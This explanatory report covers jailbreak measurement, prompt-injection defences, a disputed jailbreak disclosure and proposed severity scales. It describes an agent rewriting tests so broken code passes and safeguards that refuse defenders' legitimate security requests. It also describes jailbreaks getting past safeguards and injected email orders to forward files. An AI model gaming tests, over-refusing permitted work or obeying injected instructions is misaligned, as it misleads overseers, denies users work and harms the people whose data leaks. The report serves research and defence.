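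Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons in November 2026, this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 18 tries for one success with the first model and 71 with the second. But getting one harmful answer achieves much less than finding a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices.

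The stronger results have changed the outlook of at least one person from the older field. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade, was fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse until recently, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard.

### The safety margin

Part of this protection burdens users. Disguised attacks often score lower on a classifier than open ones, so a developer can lower the cutoff to catch them, which also blocks requests that look only slightly suspicious. Anthropic calls this extra band of blocked requests the *safety margin*. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 after a suspension, it said it had made the margin for cyberattacks wider than on earlier models.

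Anthropic sorts computer security requests into four groups. It forbids the first outright, which includes writing ransomware. The second includes penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and is routine work for security professionals, but criminals would do the same things. Fable 5 is meant to refuse these requests too, until Anthropic can better tell who is asking. The third group, which includes scanning systems that anyone can reach, carries little risk, but the margin still blocks a large fraction of it. The fourth is harmless work such as debugging and installing security updates, and the margin blocks some of that too.

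The burden a margin places on legitimate users therefore depends on the subject. Few people ask a chatbot about anything close to nerve agents, so a strict filter for weapons can refuse as little as 0.05% of traffic, though Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. In computer security, defenders and attackers ask for nearly the same things, so a wide margin mostly turns away defenders, who outnumber attackers. Some of the attackers it stops will go to a cheaper model. Checking users' identities would let a company narrow the margin for people it trusts, but an attacker could then try to steal or fake a trusted identity.

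A safety score that counts only refusals would reward a developer for making a model refuse more and more requests, including harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) therefore introduced an index that measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Prompt injection allows something closer to the first goal, because much of the harm comes from actions that ordinary software can block. Computer security has solved a similar problem. Early websites often built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who entered part of a command as their name could make the database delete or reveal records. Programmers tried to filter out suspicious text, but attackers kept finding new ways to write it. The lasting fix was to send the command and the visitor's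 text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command.

A language model has no such separation. It receives the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of tokens, and must infer which instructions to follow. Developers can train it to rank some sources above others. Timm and colleagues recommend this for jailbreaks, so that a user's message can't override the developer's rules. But training only makes mistakes less likely. Even after GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red, some attacks of kinds not included in its training still succeeded.

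CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, puts the separation into the software around the model. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in his last email:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find Bob's last email, extract the name of the document, fetch it, send it to Bob.
2. A second model reads the email and extracts the name. It can't send anything or use any other tool.
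3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before every action it checks a set of rules, such as one that lets confidential files go only to people who already have access to them.

Even if the email contains an order to forward the user's files to a stranger, no step of the program does that, and the second model has no means of doing it. This stays true however many times the attacker rewrites the order, so an adaptive search doesn't help. The protection depends on a few hundred or thousand lines of software that people can inspect, rather than on how a model with billions of parameters will react to new text.

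The guarantee doesn't stop an injected sentence from misleading the second model about the facts, so the model might still extract the wrong document or write a false summary. The rules have to catch any resulting harm, and somebody has to write them for every tool.

The design also makes the assistant less useful. In its designers' tests on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL does badly on requests such as "do whatever this email asks", because the first model can't plan steps that depend on text it isn't allowed to see. When the rules don't settle whether an action is allowed, the software can ask the user to approve it, but people who get many such approval requests tend to accept them without reading.

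The method also does not carry over to jailbreaks, where the instructions come from the user and the harm lies in the answer itself. The software has no separate action to block, so developers have to rely on filters that judge the content of requests and answers, and a patient enough attacker may eventually get past them.

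## Do vulnerability reports and severity scores suit jailbreaks?

Even the best-defended chatbots have weaknesses that somebody will eventually find. That person has to decide whom to tell, and the developer has to decide how serious the weakness is and how fast to act. Software companies spent decades working out procedures for this, and AI developers have started to borrow them. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic had no agreed procedure for handling a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic's newest models went offline for more than two weeks because the two disagreed about how serious it was.

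### How software companies handle flaws

Suppose a researcher discovers that an online shop's software lets any customer read other customers' orders. If she publishes the details at once, criminals can use them before the shop fixes the flaw. If she tells only the shop, it may do nothing. *Coordinated disclosure* is a compromise in which she reports the flaw privately and gives the shop a limited time, usually a few months, to fix it before she publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, add that researchers could traditionally share a finding privately with other affected parties during that time.

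One flaw often affects many companies because they all use the same component. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has collected reports of flaws, helped the affected companies agree on fixes and published advisories once the fixes are out. As a result, no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

In a *bug bounty*, a company also pays outsiders for reports. It publishes a list of what it will pay for, so it has to know in advance what counts as a flaw.

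The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. The non-profit Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams owns it, and the current version is 4.0. CVSS turns answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. Some questions cover how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, and others cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Barreno's and Huang's groups used much the same violations to classify attacks on learning systems.

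These procedures assume a specific flaw that a patch can remove. Once the shop's programmers add the missing check, the researcher's trick fails every time, so everybody knows when it is safe to publish. They also assume that people agree on what counts as a violation, and in the shop's case nobody would argue that customers should be able to read each other's orders. Neither assumption held in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

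### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government did not object.

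Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials about this on the night of Thursday, June 11, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary.

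Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, wrote that the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or take it down, and that Amodei declined. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

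At about 5:30 p.m. on June 12, the White House sent Anthropic a letter placing both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls this the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model. A British member of parliament complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight.

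Amazon said little in public. A spokesperson said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. According to Axios' sources, Amazon had told officials that the jailbreak gave access to parts of the Mythos model that posed a national security threat.

Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. After reviewing Amazon's report for two weeks, Anthropic said that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation. She told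 Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". One official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. Another person familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

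Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, which was apparently nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, while the government worried about what the model behind the safeguards could do if somebody extended the bypass. That worry was reasonable when the finding was a day old, because jailbreaks do get extended. The UK AI Security Institute had also tested Fable 5 and got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. Over two more days, it extended its jailbreak so that the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps using software tools. Axios and Anthropic both point to Amazon's report as what alarmed Washington, though SiliconANGLE at first thought it was the institute's jailbreak.

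Anthropic has the better evidence on the finding, though much of it comes from its own tests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If they did think this of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why one narrow bypass justified a worldwide shutdown.

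The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the set consisted of more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

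Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found, so some users may still get much the same help. This fits Anthropic's view that the bypass had only reached requests that are probably harmless and are blocked as a safety margin. If the help were dangerous, passing these requests to Opus 4.8 would make little sense.

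### Scoring a jailbreak

During the suspension, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it scores them on four axes:

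| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output greatly speeds up the work of security experts | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
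| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The first axis, capability gain, depends on how much security expertise the model supplies, while the third, ease of weaponization, depends on how much the attacker has to know about manipulating chatbots. A jailbreak might need a very skilled prompter and still give that person abilities they could not have had alone. Capability gain falls if the model produces many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, because the attacker then has to supply that expertise.

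The scores add up to one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow or unreliable technique has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix.

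A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores, however broad, easy or well known it is. Amazon's finding would get this rating based on Anthropic's test results. The rule makes part of the dispute testable, since anyone with access to the other models can give them the same task and compare the results. It also favours the company that published it. An official concerned about what the model might do after a further bypass could fairly object that the scale measures only what a jailbreak has achieved so far.

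Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component used by a huge number of programs. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a certain piece of text. The flaw became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would have zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects the flaw.

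Log4Shell got the maximum CVSS base score of 10 when it became public and still has it, because the base score describes what an attacker can do to an unpatched server. A CJS level, by contrast, describes how much a model adds to what attackers already have, so it applies only to a particular model at a particular time. The level can also rise. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak for one DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its more capable successor, so the same text could earn a higher score on the newer model.

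Measuring severity this way makes sense for a single finding, since a developer who blocks what every scanner can do protects nobody. But it can be misleading across the industry. One company's model, once jailbroken, might find a kind of flaw that no other tool can find, so its jailbreaks score high. A year later, four competitors might have models that can do the same and are just as easy to jailbreak. If those models count as existing tools, a new jailbreak of any of the five scores zero, although attackers have more help than before. The FAR.AI leaderboard suggests this could happen, because it shows large differences in how cheaply an attacker could jailbreak leading models. One fix would be to compare each model only with tools that help without being jailbroken.

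Other groups chose different axes. Four days before Anthropic announced its proposal, CNAS suggested universality, unlocks, diffusion and depth. The first three roughly correspond to breadth, capability gain and discoverability. *Depth* is whether a jailbreak works for one answer, for a whole conversation or for a long task that an agent carries out by itself. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 became deeper over those two days, and Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth. CNAS also wanted government bodies to do the scoring. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported attack, try it on other companies' models and choose a response, from a patch to cutting off public access. *Jailbreak Evaluation*, by the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, describes an earlier scheme that was also modelled on CVSS. Its first dimension is a jailbreak's "blast radius".

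In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*), which are close to the first three of Anthropic's axes. More importantly, the proposal now comes from a body that represents several competing developers, so a common scale has a better chance of adoption. But a common scale doesn't determine who does the scoring, and the companies named above would be grading findings about their own products.

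### Reporting a jailbreak

In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak for a model from SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok. The company's bug bounty excluded problems with the model's answers and told people to report them by email instead. Barton-Cooper sent screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

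Barton-Cooper, who works at the AI safety training programme MATS, told this story in the August 2026 article with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. They describe three problems with how companies handle reports.

The most basic problem is that *many companies have no channel for reporting jailbreaks*. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have, which cover traditional flaws such as access to other users' accounts. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but can't describe the method that produced it and gets no acknowledgement. On a separate form for legal complaints, Google warns that it may take no action.

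The second problem is *secrecy*. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from people they accept into a programme, who must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Coordinated disclosure lets researchers publish after a few months, but these agreements have no end date. They also make it unclear whether someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. People who refuse to sign have no safe way to report such a jailbreak, and testing for one may break the company's terms of use.

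The third is that *companies grade the reports themselves*, often by criteria they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model withstood outside testing has a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others, but companies still dispute its severity ratings and decide alone when to fix a problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may make this worse, since a written record that a company knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence.

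Both have a stake in this because they find jailbreaks and want companies to act on them. But most of their evidence is in companies' published rules, which anyone can check.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids many of these problems. It is open to anyone and requires no secrecy agreement. Researchers aren't paid, but they can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set it up after the suspension, while its weapons programme remained closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that outside pressure, rather than the size of the risk, explains this difference, which is plausible. Anthropic may also have kept the weapons programme closed because a leaked weapons jailbreak could do more harm, but that would justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, not the existence of a jailbreak.

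For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modeled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited period of confidentiality, it would help the finder publish and would release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each company took to fix them.

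Parts of this already exist. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems directly into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and companies can still ignore its reports.

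### What a patch can't do

Google's objection raises the question of whether a company can fix a jailbreak at all. CNAS explains that this is hard because a model learns from examples which requests to refuse, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. More examples make the model's judgment more accurate, but it will always misjudge some requests.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case partly supports them. Anthropic had a classifier for Amazon's technique within about two and a half weeks, much less than the few months software companies usually get. Google is therefore wrong if it means that reports of individual jailbreaks are useless in the short term.

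But this kind of fix is weaker than a software patch. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and the tests against adaptive attackers give good reason to doubt it would hold against someone who studied the new classifier and changed the technique. Even the original technique still works occasionally, and an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, so these occasional successes may not matter in this case, but they would for a jailbreak that revealed something dangerous in a single answer.

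Fixing a jailbreak can also affect legitimate users. Adding the missing check to the online shop takes nothing away from honest customers, but Anthropic's classifier made Fable 5 less useful for ordinary programming. A company that responded to every report this way would gradually block more legitimate work. This is a good reason to score severity before fixing anything, so that a company doesn't inconvenience all its users over a CJS-0.

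A jailbreak report is therefore more like a new spam message sent to a filter's maker than a bug report. The maker adds the message and variations on it to the training data, and the filter gets better at catching messages of that kind. The parts of disclosure that work for jailbreaks are those that quickly get examples to everyone who needs them. A neutral body that collects reports and passes them to every developer would be at least as useful for jailbreaks as for software, because the same attack often works on several models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want this body to host shared data for training classifiers, which CERT/CC never needed to do for patches.

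Publication practices need more changes. Once most users have installed a software patch, publishing the details of the vulnerability does limited harm. But a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on another company's model, or on an open model that thousands of people have downloaded and nobody can update. For dangerous subjects, the exact prompts may have to stay secret for years. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, while researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period. The set period matters more than it does for software, because a company may never block every variation of a jailbreak.

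Severity scores tend to suit prompt injections better than jailbreaks. When a prompt injection makes an assistant send a user's files to a stranger, the attack has a victim and clearly breaches confidentiality, so CVSS can score it much as it would any other leak. In *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, the bug bounty company Intigriti likewise calls CVSS the right tool for many AI security findings but not for AI safety. A jailbreak may leave the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability intact, and the harm depends on what the user does with the answer. Somebody has to judge how much the answer would help a criminal, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions about the same finding.

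## How do security and alignment researchers define harm?

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Fable 5 partly because they judged harm differently. Security researchers, alignment researchers and safety engineers can also study the same failure and disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, because their fields developed to address different kinds of damage.

### Three ways to describe a failure

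Security researchers start with something worth protecting, which they call an asset, such as a company's training data, the model itself or a job the model does. In Lin, Sun and Shroff's *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), a security problem combines an asset, an adversary who wants to damage or exploit it, and a vulnerability that lets them, so a failure without an adversary is not a security problem. Researchers then name the property that the attack violated, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability.

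Alignment researchers judge harm by comparing what a system does, and what it seems to be aiming at, with what people intended. An attacker can cause a mismatch, but so can a badly chosen training objective. Whether there is a mismatch also depends on whose intentions count, since a chatbot's developer and its user often want different things.

System safety engineers ask what damage a system could do to the people and things around it, including damage it does while working exactly as its designers specified. A factory robot can follow its programmed path and still crush someone who steps in the way.

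### Khlaaf's case against borrowing from security

AI developers have taken many of their methods from security, including threat models, bug bounties and red teaming. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that these methods suit a different purpose. Khlaaf wrote the report for the security company Trail of Bits and reposted it as a preprint in 2026.

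Khlaaf's main point is that security work protects a system from its surroundings, while safety work protects the surroundings from the system. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first. A threat model for this system would cover someone stealing or altering patient records, but not the system repeatedly sending one kind of patient to the back of the queue when nobody has interfered with it.

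Khlaaf similarly criticises scores such as CVSS, which rate single vulnerabilities and can't show whether the whole system's design is dangerous. The term "red teaming" has also changed meaning. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf thinks is closer to what engineers call stress testing. A customer who hears that a model has passed red teaming may therefore assume that somebody tested how well the company deals with an attack.

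Khlaaf argues that alignment doesn't fill the gap because calling it safety confuses safety with meeting a requirement. An engineer's requirement describes what a system is for. For example, a driverless car must get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement limits the damage the car may do, such as by forbidding it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, speed up or swerve sharply. A car could meet the first requirement on every trip and still cause crashes. Khlaaf therefore treats alignment as one more requirement, and thinks that developers who call it safety have excused themselves from asking whom their system might hurt when it does what they want.

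Khlaaf's alternative is a standard engineering procedure. The assessor picks one use of the system, lists the *hazards* (conditions that could lead to harm) and rates each one:

$$\text{risk} = \text{probability of the hazard} \times \text{severity of the harm}.$$

In one of Khlaaf's examples, a language model whose answers favour some groups of people over others is rated "critical" in severity, with a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten. The assessor has to choose a particular use because the same model may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Aviation regulators certify particular aircraft designs rather than flying machines in general, and Khlaaf thinks it is similarly a mistake to begin by assessing a chatbot for everything people might do with it.

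The argument about direction is convincing, and the hospital's problem is a real gap in a threat model. But the formula needs a probability, which is hard to supply when somebody is trying to cause the hazard. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, point out that a failure which happens by accident once in a million times may happen every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. Let $P(x)$ be how often ordinary users send the input $x$, and $h(x)$ the harm that follows. A safety engineer estimates the quantity on the left, and a security researcher looks for the one on the right:

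$$\sum_x P(x)\,h(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_x h(x).$$

If a chatbot gets ten million requests a day and one in a million draws out a dangerous response, ordinary users will get such a response about ten times a day. That hardly changes the average, but an attacker who finds the wording can use it repeatedly. Khlaaf allows for this by treating an attack as one kind of hazard and making the threat model part of a larger safety assessment. That seems right, though Khlaaf concedes that nobody yet has a good way to estimate the probabilities for learned systems.

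The argument about alignment shows only that a system can do what its developers intend and still be unsafe. It doesn't show that developers can make a system safe without aligning it, because the lane rule protects other drivers only if the car obeys it. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule into the code. Khlaaf notes that the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so making such a model obey a safety requirement is itself an alignment problem. Refusal training is an attempt to solve this problem for requirements such as "do not explain how to make nerve gas".

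In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a still broader alternative to the engineers' definition of safety, in which any research that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. They argue that counting only engineering methods would exclude philosophical work on what alignment should aim for, as well as proposals to license powerful models. They object equally to reserving the word "safety" for future catastrophes, since that leaves out bias, privacy and misinformation. They accept that their own definition would exclude research on decisions that are unjust or illegitimate but cause no measurable harm.

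### Sorting failures by intent

Lin and colleagues instead assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attacks to security. They illustrate the distinction with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message.

If noise on the line is the only danger, Alice can add a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes it from what he receives, and if a few letters have changed by accident, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key shared only with Bob, even if those changes do the same damage to the message as noise would.

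Separating safety from security by intent makes sense when the two need different tools, but with chatbots they often need the same ones. If a curious student and a would-be poisoner ask the same question and get the same dangerous answer, sorting by intent makes the first case a safety failure and the second a security failure, even though the model, the answer and the remedy are the same. The developer usually can't tell which of them asked. People who attack chatbots for fun and mean no harm, a group Qi and colleagues mention, are also hard to classify. Lin and colleagues recognize the difficulty and place misuse where safety and security overlap. Their table for chatbots lists not giving harmful instructions as a safety concern and stopping people who jailbreak the model to get them as a security concern.

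Intent is more useful for deciding how to test a safeguard than for sorting failures afterwards. A developer can sample ordinary conversations to estimate how often ordinary users will see something harmful, but needs an adaptive attack to find out how well the safeguard resists attackers. A safeguard can do well on the first test and badly on the second, so, as Qi and colleagues argue, a successful jailbreak doesn't prove that refusal training is worthless. The training may still prevent a great deal of accidental harm.

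### Whether a model can be safe by itself

All of this assumes that people can tell whether a model is safe by examining it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, think this is mostly impossible, at least for misuse. Their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures its reader to a fake website. The email may say only that a project is due and that the details are behind a link. The harm comes from the website, which the model has no access to, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

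Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem with bioterrorism and disinformation. Most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask is ordinary biology. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. The model lacks the information that separates good uses from bad ones, so developers who rely on it to prevent harm will both miss misuse and refuse innocent people. They would put most defences where the harm happens, such as in the email scanners that already catch phishing.

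They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They also listed intimate images made without consent, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. They corrected the essay and added that many developers sensibly have their models refuse all intimate images anyway. Users lose fairly little when a model refuses every nude picture, whereas refusing every email would make the product useless.

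That correction suggests a better rule than the essay's title. A safeguard makes more sense in the model when fewer innocent requests look like the harmful ones. This favours a strict filter for weapons, even if some attackers get past it, because it affects few ordinary users. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies much better to computer security, where the requests refused as a safety margin come mostly from defenders. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, likewise concludes that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

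Some of the essay is also out of date. In 2024, a model that helped with phishing wrote an email and did little else. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake website and collects the passwords has evidence of a crime in its context, and its developer can reasonably expect it to refuse. An attacker can respond by dividing the job among several accounts or models, so that each again lacks the context to recognize the crime. The essay's advice to measure *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people can already do, is less dated. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks measures nearly the same thing under the name "capability gain".

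### Four cases

The differences are easier to see when all three groups look at the same events:

| Case | Security | Alignment | System safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets weapon instructions from a chatbot | The safeguards failed, though the developer's data and systems may be untouched | The model did what its user wanted and its developer did not | The answer could get people killed, whether the user tricked the model or simply asked |
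| A hidden instruction makes an agent leak its user's files | An outsider breached the user's confidentiality | The agent did something that neither its user nor its developer wanted | The user suffers, and the design made it possible |
| An agent cheats on its task unprompted | There is no attacker | This is a standard example of misalignment | The damage depends on what the task was for |
| A model refuses one group's legitimate requests | Part of the public loses a service, but nobody attacked it | It is a failure if the developer intended equal treatment | The group suffers even if the model works as specified |

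Prompt injection, the second case, fits the security column well because the files are clearly an asset, they have an owner, and the outsider has no right to them. Computer security researchers have long used the term *confused deputy* for a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its access. The developer can also apply a familiar remedy by limiting what the program can do, as CaMeL does.

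With the weapon instructions, even the asset is hard to identify. Much of the dangerous knowledge is in libraries, and it doesn't belong to the developer, so it is hard to call it a secret and the jailbreak a breach of confidentiality. One could also say that the user exceeded their permissions. An administrator of an ordinary computer system can list who may open which file, but a chatbot's permissions depend on what a request means, and no one can list every meaning in advance.

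Qi and colleagues suggest that the asset is the guardrail itself. They were answering critics who said that jailbreaks didn't matter because the bomb instructions people got from the models of the time were too naive to use. In their view, an attacker who removes a property the system was supposed to have has caused a security failure, even if the answer is useless. They added that studying how guardrails break would prepare researchers for models whose answers were more dangerous, which was good advice given how much more capable models have become since 2024. But this definition makes every successful bypass look equally bad. A model tricked into swearing has lost the same property as one tricked into explaining nerve gas, and researchers can distinguish the two only by estimating the damage outside the system.

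A jailbreak would count as an integrity violation in the old spam taxonomies, and that describes the attack accurately. But spam filter operators were protecting their own inboxes or their customers', so the system's users were also the victims. A jailbreak mostly threatens people who have never used the chatbot. The attack comes from outside the system, as security researchers expect, but the system then causes harm in the outside world, which is what safety engineers study. A company can't tell how much a jailbreak matters by looking only at the attack. If it considers only the possible damage, it will underestimate how often a determined person can cause it.

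Security definitions of harm barely cover an agent that cheats unprompted, though some researchers would include it by treating the model as an untrusted insider. Lin and colleagues would call the cheating a safety failure, because no malicious person caused it. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a program and instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. In a practice exercise this hurts nobody, so a safety engineer might record no harm. An alignment researcher would still want to know about it, because the same habit could hide a fault in the software for a car's brakes.

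The fourth case can go unnoticed by all three groups, because no single refusal reveals it. A model might refuse 20 of every 1,000 legitimate requests from one group of users and 80 of every 1,000 from another equally large group. Its overall rate of false refusals would be 5%, and a developer who checked only that figure would not learn that the second group is refused four times as often. Alignment is a poor standard here if it means matching the developer's intentions, because a developer who never thought about the second group had no intentions about it for the model to violate.

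Khlaaf and Lin's group both count bias as a safety problem, so their definitions include the fourth case. But *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports that most leading developers have no threshold for discrimination in the policies that set out when a model is too dangerous to release without more protection. Those policies cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The two exceptions Silva names are Nvidia's policy, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes.

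### What the publication record shows

Silva also used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook papers on AI ethics, the field that studies discrimination, privacy and similar harms. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

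These figures partly reflect how Silva set up the study. The model had to give each paper a single label, and its instructions defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. A paper about racial bias would therefore normally count as ethics, even if it was presented as safety research. The finding that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements depends less on how the papers were labeled. It suggests that safety researchers mostly study harms that a program can count. A program can count refusals much more easily than it can track what happens to the people refused.

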